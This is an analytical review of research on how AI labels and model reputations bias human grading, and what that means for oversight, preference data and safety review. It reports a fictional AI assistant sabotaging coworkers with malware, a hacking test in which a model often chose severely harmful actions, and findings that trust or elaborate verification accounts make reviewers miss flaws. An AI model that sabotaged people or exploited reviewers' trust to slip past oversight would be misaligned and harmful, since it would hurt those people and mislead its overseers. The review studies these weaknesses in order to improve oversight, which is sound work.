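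A label can also make a model less persuasive with little loss of trust if it gives people a reason to argue. Someone composing an objection may take in less of the next reply. Trust surveys and persuasion experiments therefore cannot replace a study of grades. The closest measure to a grade in these experiments is the rating of how persuasive ChatGPT had been, which fell the most of the outcomes that the warnings changed.

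### A model's reputation and how its answers read

Labels would be less of a problem if models' reputations were accurate, which can be checked for political slant. In *Measuring perceived slant* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as the death penalty. They showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments of the answers' slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes the material respondents saw as anonymized, so the models' names were hidden. The study did not show the same answer under different labels, so it measures how slanted the text seems to readers, not how a model's reputation affects their judgment.

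Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all of the models leaned left. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. xAI, the maker of Grok, came second. The average answers from Google and from the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Grok came out as the most left-leaning.

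At the time, then, Grok's answers leaned the opposite way from its reputation, and the mismatch has persisted in later models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation of models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which Grok still leaned left more often than not. Grok's fact-checks on X did not obviously favor Republicans either. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. People who choose or avoid Grok for its politics seem to rely heavily on its name and owner.

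Readers' own politics affected their opinion of the answers even when the models weren't named. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned their way higher than the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. Some of this could be a halo effect, since people may see an answer as fair because they like it. However, when the researchers instructed models to answer neutrally, readers found the new answers less slanted and better. Because the instruction changed the text, this is firmer evidence that readers were responding to what the answers said.

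A follow-up experiment could show some readers the same answers with the models' names attached. Under Grok's name, a left-leaning answer would seem less left-leaning if readers assimilated it to Grok's reputation, and more left-leaning if they contrasted it with that reputation. The researchers have published their data, so the blind half of the experiment is already done.

### When one AI's misconduct counts against the others

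People can also judge a model more harshly for something another model did. In the first of two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 Americans read about a workplace assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed ordinary software. In the other, it deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which got its coworkers into trouble.

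Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to behave immorally in various ways. Chatbot assistants in general scored 3.93 after the sabotage and 2.74 after the harmless installation. Human assistants in general also scored higher after a human assistant's sabotage (3.49 against 2.67), and the increase was not significantly smaller than for chatbots.

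In the second experiment, 684 people read the same story about an assistant called Ezal and rated AIs in general and humans in general. Sabotage raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but barely changed the rating for humans when Ezal was human (4.05 and 4.15). People who read about the AI's sabotage also thought AIs in general less deserving of moral concern. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than they see humans.

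They call this a double standard and say that people judged AIs more harshly, which is a little misleading because even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans. One bad example changed their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans, and some difference of this sort is reasonable. People have known many humans, so they learn very little about humanity from one more dishonest office worker. They know much less about AIs, and two AI products may well run on the same underlying model.

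Nobody in these experiments graded an answer, and the incident was fictional. Manoli and colleagues also describe earlier research by Longoni and colleagues, which is closer to grading because it concerns mistakes rather than malice. In 13 experiments about government welfare programs, an AI's wrong decision affected people's opinions of other AIs more than a human official's wrong decision affected their opinions of other humans.

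If grades behave in the same way, a scandal at one company could also lower the grades of its competitors' models. A comparison between two AI models might still be valid, because both would lose about the same amount. But the scandal would distort comparisons between an AI and a human expert, and between grades given before and after it.

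## Do people mark an answer down when it is labelled as AI-written?

On average they do, though not by much. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people into one estimate. People responded slightly less favorably to AI than to a human alternative (d = −0.21).

The effect varies widely around that average. The full estimates, published online as *Descriptive Statistics*, imply that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favor the AI.

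Few of these experiments involved grading a text. They were published between 2002 and 2023, and nearly half of the results concerned systems described as algorithms. The measure closest to a grade is the "cognitive" response, which is what people think of the AI rather than what they feel or do about it. Cognitive responses averaged −0.11, but those published since 2020 averaged 0.02, which is no penalty. The averages for feelings (−0.17) and behavior (−0.19) remained negative over the same period.

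Research on news is closer to the question. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Kim, Lee and Park found that people considered news slightly less credible under an AI label than under a human one. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies from the same year, found mostly null or conditional results and no uniform AI penalty. These conclusions are compatible because small studies often miss small effects. If the true penalty is 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 100 people per label has about a 70% chance of missing it, so a review that counts how many such studies found a significant effect will find mostly nulls.

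### Varying the true author and the stated author

Researchers can measure a label effect by giving the same text two different labels. Many use only human-written texts, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, so they can't learn whether AI writes better or worse than people do. Researchers who label every text truthfully can't separate the effect of the label from the quality of the writing, because every AI text carries an AI label.

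A crossed design avoids both problems by putting texts from both kinds of author under both labels, so that half of the labels are false. These are the average quality ratings, out of 5, from the first of Festor and colleagues' two experiments on relationship advice, leaving out the group that saw no label:

| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

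The label effect, read across the rows, is 0.12 for the human advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's, an average of 0.17. The effect of the true author, read down the columns, averages 0.44 in GPT-4's favor. The two label effects differ by 0.10. A large difference of this kind, called an interaction, would mean that the AI label lowers ratings more for one kind of text than the other, but this one could easily be chance (p = .36).

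If the researchers had used only truthful labels, they would have compared 3.91 with 3.64 and found an advantage of 0.27 for GPT-4. That figure is the author effect minus the label effect (0.44 − 0.17), so it understates the effect of the writing itself by more than a third.

In Kim and colleagues' meta-analysis, the penalty for labelling news as AI-written was larger when a human had really written the article, so it is useful to vary the true author as well as the label. This pattern may not extend to other kinds of text, because in the table above the AI label lowered scores for human advice slightly less than for GPT-4's advice.

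### The penalty for empathic advice

Many participants in the first experiment misremembered the label, so Festor and colleagues suspected that it had been too easy to overlook. In their second experiment, they repeated the label on every page, next to an icon of a person or a robot, and dropped the unlabelled group.

Among the 500 people in the final sample, advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 for quality and advice labelled as AI averaged 3.60 (d = 0.26, p = .002). The actual author had about twice as large an effect, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and human advice 3.46 (d = 0.53). The penalty for the AI label again did not differ reliably between GPT-4's advice and human advice.

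Festor and colleagues call the evidence for a bias against AI limited. That seems a little too dismissive of the quality ratings, since the label changed them half as much as replacing a person's advice with GPT-4's did.

Participants also rated three kinds of empathy. The label significantly affected only emotional empathy, which averaged 3.41 under the human label and 3.08 under the AI label. Who actually wrote the text had no detectable effect on that rating. The emotional empathy question asked whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations" to the person seeking advice. Someone who believes the author is a machine has good reason to answer no, whatever the text is like, so the lower rating is hardly a bias.

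The other two questions were whether the author seemed to detect the person's emotional state and seemed motivated to engage with them. Both ratings were better under the human label, but neither difference met the threshold of p < .01 (p = .04 and p = .012).

The drop in quality ratings is harder to justify, because participants were asked whether they would be satisfied with the advice. Even so, a person facing a breakup might reasonably prefer advice from someone who has been through one. That preference is a weaker reason to lower a grade for accuracy.

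### Popular questions and a news article

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) used more ordinary questions, such as what started the Second World War. The researchers took 25 popular questions from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow and paired a human answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. The 846 participants chose between the two answers, and some could see which one came from an AI.

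People mostly chose the AI's answer whether or not they knew the source. Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%. If people chose the human answer 30% of the time without labels, they would choose it about 32% of the time with labels.

The paper's claim that this shift is statistically significant is doubtful. The researchers calculated their margins of error by grouping participants by gender, which is unreliable with so few groups. This gave a standard error of 0.051 for an effect of 0.109. A conventional calculation with 3,206 choices gives at least 0.07, which would make the effect non-significant. The shift agrees with other research, but this experiment adds little evidence for it. Participants also saw labels on both answers at once, so they may have marked up the answer labelled as human instead of marking down the one labelled as AI.

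*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides firmer evidence. The researchers surveyed a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people slightly less interested in the policy (0.096 points on a four-point scale). It had no detectable effect on how much they supported the policy or worried about misinformation online.

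The comparison group saw no label, but people reading what looks like a BBC page probably assume that a journalist wrote it. What looks like a penalty for AI may therefore partly be a preference for human writing. The notice also named ChatGPT, so some of the penalty may be a reaction to that product rather than to AI in general.

Half of the participants first read a short introduction to generative AI, which mentioned that news organizations had started using it. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply a penalty of about 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. They suggest the introduction made AI seem normal.

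If that is right, the penalty should fade as people get used to AI. The large meta-analysis is consistent with this, since it found near-zero cognitive responses since 2020. However, Wang and colleagues tested several such interactions, and this one met only the ordinary threshold of p < .05.

### Labels and persuasion

If people think an AI-labelled text is less accurate, they might also find it less convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. GPT-4o wrote one message in favor of each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and each participant read one of the messages. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

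The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The increase differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

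Inattention can't explain the result, since 94.6% of people given the AI label and 89.3% of those given the human label believed the label. The confidence interval doesn't rule out a modest effect, in which the AI label reduced persuasion by up to about 30% compared with the human label, or about 18% compared with no label. The comparison with no label matters more for laws that require AI labels, because human-written text would normally have none.

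Neither experiment found that an AI label changed people's views on a policy. Only Wang and colleagues found that it affected perceived accuracy. Their sample was more than twice as large, so they could detect a smaller effect. Gallegos and colleagues also used a different label, which called the AI an expert. This may have raised expectations of its ability enough to offset any distrust of machines.

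Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm opinions about and corrected factual errors in the messages. The experiment therefore can't show whether a label would help readers catch a faulty argument, which matters more for oversight.

People may also react to an AI label differently when they judge advice than when they take it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant difference when they only evaluated the content. Graders usually only evaluate, so the label may affect their grades less. But Festor and colleagues' participants also only evaluated the advice, and they still marked it down when it was labelled as AI.

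### Physicians who graded blind

A study of physicians offers tentative evidence that expert graders ignore AI labels. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the responses from 1 to 5, knowing that they came from AI. Later the same physicians rated responses from either an AI or a human without knowing which. The median scores in the two stages did not differ significantly (p = 0.90).

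Comparing the two stages gives weak evidence about labels, because the physicians graded different answers in each, and the blind stage included human ones. A difference in quality could hide a penalty for AI. Suppose that the AI answers would average 4.2 without a label, the human answers would average 3.6, and knowing that an answer comes from an AI lowers its grade by 0.3 points. The first stage would then average 3.9, and so would a blind stage with equal numbers of AI and human answers.

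Medians make the problem worse. On a five-point scale the median can stay at 4 while many individual grades change.

A more useful result from the study is that the physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the responses cited, a problem that removing the label would not have fixed.

### When the penalty is larger

Evidence is mixed for the common expectation that people mind AI more in emotional tasks than in factual ones. In the large meta-analysis, the average effect was −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The difference was larger between people's reports of their feelings (−0.31) and their thoughts (−0.11). But the meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* found a stronger bias in judgments of meaning than in emotional judgments.

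Studies of creative writing also give inconsistent results. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people rated creative writing lower when they learned that AI had written all or part of it. The researchers struggled to reduce this bias. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), the same two short stories carried an AI label, a human label or no label, and the labels did not reliably change readers' evaluations.

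Readers thought that a story labelled as AI-written had taken far less time to write and refine, and those who imagined less time enjoyed the story less. This suggests that labels may matter most where people value effort, as with a poem, which can seem better for having taken a month to write, rather than a correct dosage. But the link between imagined time and enjoyment is only a correlation, and readers who disliked a story may have concluded that nobody spent long on it.

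An AI label seems to do little to lower people's ratings of factual texts, which give readers less to admire. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people were about as confident in scientific abstracts labelled as AI-written as in those labelled as human-written.

Attitudes to AI probably matter, though few studies test this properly. In *Know Your Author*, readers with negative attitudes were less willing to recommend AI-labelled stories, while readers with positive attitudes marked them down little or not at all. Festor and colleagues found that people who liked AI rated the advice higher in general, but the researchers used attitudes only to adjust the ratings, so this doesn't show whether the label affected those people less. Gallegos and colleagues found that older people were more likely than younger ones to respond worse to the AI label than to the human one.

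The penalty also depends on who the AI is compared with. The large meta-analysis found an average of −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. Some of the apparent penalty for AI may therefore be a bonus for expertise. The experiments on medical advice in the first section compared AI with a nurse or a physician, so they can't separate the two effects.

The label's effect also depends on whether people see AI and human work together. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. The AI label lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, which Jakesch and colleagues call the Replicant Effect. The large meta-analysis shows a similar pattern, with an average of −0.38 when each participant responded to both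 AI and a human and −0.19 when each responded to only one.

*Human or machine?*, a 2026 experiment on translation, also found lower scores for texts labelled as AI. Each participant scored texts under both labels, and the averages were 12.35 out of 15 for AI and 13.67 for human. Participants also made more revisions to the texts labelled as AI (7.48 against 6.35). The paper reports an effect size (d) of 0.65, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.93.

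Festor, Gallegos and their colleagues showed each participant only one kind of label. Someone who sees both has a reason to compare the two kinds of author, and may also guess what the researchers are testing. A grader working through a batch of answers, some labelled "human" and some "AI", may well be harsher on the AI answers than these results suggest.

Finally, a label may lead people to overestimate how much of the work AI did. Wang and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assume that AI did everything. AI graders may make a similar distinction between AI assistance and full AI authorship. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers penalized papers for disclosing that AI had done all the work, but not for disclosing AI assistance.

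### When people like the work first

How highly people rate a work can also affect whether they believe a human made it. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference, in which a viewer who is moved by a picture concludes that a mind with something to say must have made it.

Chen and colleagues analyzed responses from 9,152 people who took the online art test and named a favorite picture. Some people call most pictures human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone, so the analysis adjusted for both. People were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favorite. The figure was almost the same for AI-made favorites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4). Recognizing famous paintings doesn't explain the effect, since it was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

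People were readier to say a human had made a picture when they liked it, whether or not a human had. They called their human-made favorites human 87% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human 65% of the time. For AI-made favorites, the figures were 68% and 46%. Liking a picture therefore changed people's criterion for answering "human" far more than their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell human-made pictures from AI-made ones.

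Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made piece as their favorite, and 80% of those who did thought a human had made it.

People named their favorite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen from those they already believed were made by humans. In the poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalyzed, the 230 readers who saw no labels rated each poem before saying who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem's quality on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. But the consent page had mentioned authorship, so readers could have been guessing who wrote each poem from the first line, and those guesses could have affected their ratings.

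Believing that a human made a picture may increase enjoyment, and enjoying a picture may make people more likely to credit a human. If the belief increases enjoyment, the association should be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and it was (24.8 points, against 16.6 among those who liked AI art most). But it remained substantial among the enthusiasts, who have less reason to mark a picture down for being AI-made. Chen and colleagues propose testing the second effect by reminding people of some unrelated reason for their pleasure and seeing whether they then become less likely to credit a human.

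Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to evaluate research abstracts. The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written, but their ratings correlated with their beliefs about authorship. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the beliefs shaped the ratings. But because participants had to guess who wrote each abstract, a bad abstract may have led them to suspect a language model.

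Reverse influence can distort even experiments that assign labels at random, if the researchers then drop people who didn't believe the label. Someone who finds a supposedly human message unconvincing may decide that an AI wrote it. Dropping that person removes a low score from the human-label group and makes the AI label look more harmful. When Gallegos and colleagues left out the doubters, more of whom had seen the human label, the gap in persuasion grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points. The 1.04-point estimate is safer because it includes everyone. Festor and colleagues' second experiment has a milder version of this risk, because they dropped 103 of their 616 participants for failing to recall what the instructions had said about the author.

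## What does the bias do to human oversight of AI?

People who grade an answer partly by its source have a good defence, because a model's past answers are evidence about its next one. Doctors similarly accept a reliable laboratory's results without repeating the tests, and this isn't considered prejudice.

### When a source's record improves a grade

Suppose that a model's answers have an average quality of 80 out of 100, and that single answers typically fall about 15 points above or below this average. A grader reads one answer and thinks it deserves 60, but the grader's readings are typically off by 10 points. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate mixes the reading with the record, and the record's share is

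w = reading error² / (reading error² + spread of answers²) = 100 / (100 + 225) ≈ 0.31

The best estimate is then about 66. A grader who always combines the two this way will typically be off by 8.3 points instead of 10. So an expectation weight of about 0.3, as in the first section's example, can be right.

How much weight a grader should give the record depends on how hard the answer is to check. A grader who can run the code and whose readings are off by 2 points should base less than 2% of the grade on the record, while one whose readings are off by 30 points should base 80% on it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a similar pattern for people who work with an automated alarm. The better they are at spotting targets themselves, the less their decisions depend on the alarm.

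Peer review offers some evidence that reputations carry information about quality. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online before the review starts. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares papers that reviewers could have looked up with papers that they could not, using more than 18,000 submissions to the 2026 conference. Among the papers that nobody could look up, average ratings rose by 0.050 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each step up a ten-step ranking of the authors' institutions. The reviewers of these papers presumably didn't know where the authors worked, so authors at prestigious institutions were probably writing slightly better papers.

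Among the papers that reviewers could look up, ratings rose by 0.071 points per step. The extra 0.021 looks like the effect of seeing the names (p = 0.008). But authors who post their papers early may differ in other ways, and the extra rise was not significant when Zhao and colleagues counted only the first author's institution (p = 0.306).

### Why the record spoils an average

The defence fails when someone averages the grades to find out how good the model is. The model's record is useful outside information for judging a single answer, but the average is meant to test that record, and every grader has already mixed it into the grades. A weather station with an imprecise thermometer could make each reading more accurate by moving it towards the forecast, but nobody could then use the readings to check the forecast.

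Suppose graders expect a model's answers to score 80 and give that expectation a weight of 0.3 in their grades. If the true quality of the answers falls from 60 to 40 after an update, the average grade falls from 66 to 52, a drop of 14 points instead of 20.

Collecting more grades doesn't remove the bias. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the average of 100 grades has a standard error of 1 point, and the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.1. Both averages center on the same wrong number, 52, so the larger sample only makes that number look more certain.

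An analyst could correct a grade of 52 to (52 − 0.3 × 80) / 0.7 = 40 if they knew that the grader expected 80 and gave that expectation a weight of 0.3. In practice, nobody knows either number, and both will differ from one grader to the next.

The error can shrink over time if graders learn from published results. If they all lowered their expectation from 80 to the last average grade of 52, the next round would average 43.6, and repeating the adjustment would bring the following round to 41.1. However, companies often release a new model before the old one's reputation has become accurate, and the new model, with its similar name, may inherit that reputation even if it behaves very differently. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer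 Claude Mythos 5.1. A reviewer who judged the newer model by the older one's record would greatly overestimate its willingness to take such an action.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

Overseers who report flaws instead of giving grades can miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the overseer's task as a signal detection problem, like a radar operator deciding whether a faint blip is an aircraft.

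Signal detection theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers that a reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that the reviewer reports by mistake. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

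A larger d′ means a sharper reviewer, and a larger c means a more lenient one.

A neutral reviewer who reports 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 and a criterion (c) of 0. The table assumes that trust in a model raises the criterion by 0.5, distrust lowers it by 0.5, and neither changes sensitivity. It shows what would happen if a neutral, a trusting and a distrusting reviewer each read 1,000 answers, 200 of them flawed.

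| Reviewer's attitude | Flawed answers reported | Sound answers reported | Flaws missed | False alarms | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the model (c = 0.5) | 63% | 9% | 73 | 72 | 199 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 80% | 20% | 40 | 160 | 320 |
| Distrusts the model (c = −0.5) | 91% | 37% | 18 | 293 | 475 |

All three reviewers read equally good answers and were equally able to tell good from bad. Yet the distrusted model received more than twice as many reports as the trusted one. If the company treats these reports as the models' track records, the reviewers' trust and distrust will seem justified, even though those attitudes caused the difference.

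A simple accuracy score would also favor the wrong reviewer, the trusting one. It is right about 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the neutral reviewer and 69% for the distrustful one, because most answers are sound and it passes most of them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of how researchers evaluate AI overseers. In their experiment, five language models checked restaurant recommendations that came with a short or long account of how an assistant had supposedly verified them, while the recommendations and evidence stayed the same. The models caught nearly every planted error whatever the account, but as it grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The planted errors were easy to catch because the evidence against them was always on display, so the experiment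 can't show whether an elaborate account would help hide a subtle error.

A reviewer may have good reason to change their criterion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. It also depends on how common flaws are. If p is the share of answers that are flawed, the best criterion is

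c = ln[ (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed flaw) ] / d′

If a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad, our reviewer should use a neutral criterion when half of the answers are flawed and raise it by 0.5 when only about 30% are. So a good record can justify a more relaxed review. But in the table, where 20% of answers are flawed, the neutral criterion is best if a missed flaw is four times as bad as a false alarm. In safety work, that ratio may be much higher, and then reviewers should be suspicious even of a model with an excellent record.

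### Do people miss more errors when they trust the source?

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on missed errors. It tested whether source labels affect people's ability to notice bad reasoning. The 505 American participants each read 32 comments on news articles about fairly neutral subjects such as digital rights. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the claim that something must be right because people have always done it. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were in that rating.

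About a fifth of the participants read that a human had written the comments, and another fifth that an AI had. Others read that a human had written them with help from an AI, or an AI with help from a human, and the rest saw no label. Every group saw the same comments, which makes this a fixed-answer experiment. People had written all of them with AI assistance.

The table gives the average ratings, along with participants' trust in the commenter on a five-point scale.

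| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human help | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI help | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

The labels did not significantly affect ratings of sound comments. But people who believed a human was the main author rated fallacious comments almost as highly as sound ones.

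A change of criterion alone would not easily produce this pattern, because a more lenient grader should also rate sound comments higher, and the scale left room for that. The shrinking difference looks more like a loss of sensitivity. But participants gave ratings rather than reporting flaws, so the published averages aren't enough to calculate d′.

The expectation-weight formula gives another way to interpret the numbers. If readers who saw no label relied only on the text, the average ratings under the human label fit a w of about 0.7 and an expectation of about 3.7, close to the rating for a sound comment. It is as if readers assumed that a person's comment would make sense and based most of the grade on that assumption.

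Participants who thought the comments were mainly human work also spent less time on them, about 25 minutes compared with 28 for everyone else. They were just as confident as the groups with AI labels, so asking how sure they were would not have warned a supervisor. Trust followed a similar pattern to the ratings of fallacies, but participants reported it after rating all the comments, so it may be a result of those ratings.

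Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments and labels to three language models. Across the labels, GPT-5.2 rated sound comments 0.65 to 0.80 points higher than fallacious ones. The difference was 1.17 to 1.34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels had no significant effect on these differences, so the models were more consistent than people, though not necessarily better at telling good reasoning from bad. People who saw no label rated sound comments 1.47 points higher, a larger difference than any model's, while people who saw the human label showed a smaller difference than all three models.

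People who saw the AI label caught fallacies nearly as well as people who saw no label. This is reassuring for oversight, because an overseer usually knows that an AI wrote the answer. The danger is greater when a person gets credit for an AI's work. If an engineer submits code that an AI mostly wrote, or an analyst signs a report that an AI drafted, the reviewer may check it less carefully, as these participants did. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment reviewed code or professional reports.

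The effect is also surprisingly large, and it needs replication before anyone relies on its size. Participants rated fallacious comments 0.82 points higher when the comments were labelled as human-written rather than AI-written. That is about five times the effect on perceived accuracy that Wang and colleagues found when they labelled a news article as AI-written. The participants were members of the public who had just read an introduction to fallacies, and half of the comments they read were flawed, which is probably a much higher share than most reviewers see. The experiment also varied only the kind of author. An AI's reputation for honesty might make readers less critical, as a human label does, but the experiment didn't test this.

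### Evidence from trained professionals

No published experiment seems to have given trained AI safety reviewers the same outputs under different models' names. The closest studies come from medicine and software.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from other specialties. Each X-ray came with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

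Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had given it (p = 0.001), while the other physicians showed no reliable difference. The AI label did not detectably change how well the radiologists' ratings separated right advice from wrong. This differs from the pattern in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because radiologists can compare the advice with an X-ray they know how to read.

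The label also had no detectable effect on the physicians' own diagnoses. Wrong advice misled them regardless of its supposed source. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the other physicians. A reviewer with a low opinion of a source may therefore still be misled by its mistakes.

A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials with a new sample of physicians and found the opposite pattern. The AI label barely changed their ratings of the advice, but their diagnoses were more accurate overall when the advice was labeled as AI. All of the advice was correct this time, so the physicians may have been more accurate because they followed advice labeled as AI more often. Doing so would have made them less accurate on any cases where the advice was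 wrong.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but headers on some passages said that an AI tool had generated them. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but did not scan them more thoroughly, as measured by how far their eyes jumped between points. Twenty reviewers said they applied the same standards to labelled and unlabelled code, while the other 12 described changes such as paying more attention to whether the logic was correct.

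The header also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the passage was highlighted on the screen. Reviewers might therefore have taken extra time because they had more to read and look at, rather than because they were more suspicious. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many the reviewers found, so we can't tell from the study whether the label changed sensitivity, criterion or neither.

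Studies of the public may overstate the problem among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The four studies that found no such bias had all recruited experts to do tasks like those in their own jobs. Other studies of this kind did find a bias, but it was much weaker than in studies that paid online workers to judge things like whether a criminal would reoffend. Safety reviewers are experts with a stake in the result, so the same may be true of them. However, wrong advice misled many radiologists reading chest X-rays, even though they were also experts doing a familiar task.

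### Preference data

The simplest way to protect preference data from this bias is to hide the models' names from the graders. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after extra training, labeled only "Response A" and "Response B".

If annotators do know the sources, reputation can outweigh a large difference in quality. In the first section's example, the strong model's label added 12 points more to the grade than the weak one's, so the weaker-sounding model's answer would have to be about 17 points better to win.

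Training on annotators' biased choices normally uses the text of the answers, not the annotators' beliefs about the models, so it would tend to reward whatever distinguishes the favored model's writing, such as its layout or tone. This is an inference, because no study here has followed a label effect from the annotators to the finished model.

Even a label that both answers share can make comparisons less reliable. The expectation shifts both grades equally, so it doesn't favor either answer, but a 10-point difference in quality shrinks to 7 points in the grades, and random error will reverse more of the choices. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the difference between sound and fallacious comments shrank by about 70% under the human label. Preferences collected from such readers would contain very little information about whether an argument is sound.

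In other projects, people check labels that an AI has already suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people who thought well of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. Participants also corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Dietz and colleagues call this kind of uncritical approval the rubber-stamp effect. The researchers who ran the experiment could not randomly assign attitudes toward AI, so something else about the people who thought well of it may explain why they corrected fewer mistakes.

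### Leaderboards

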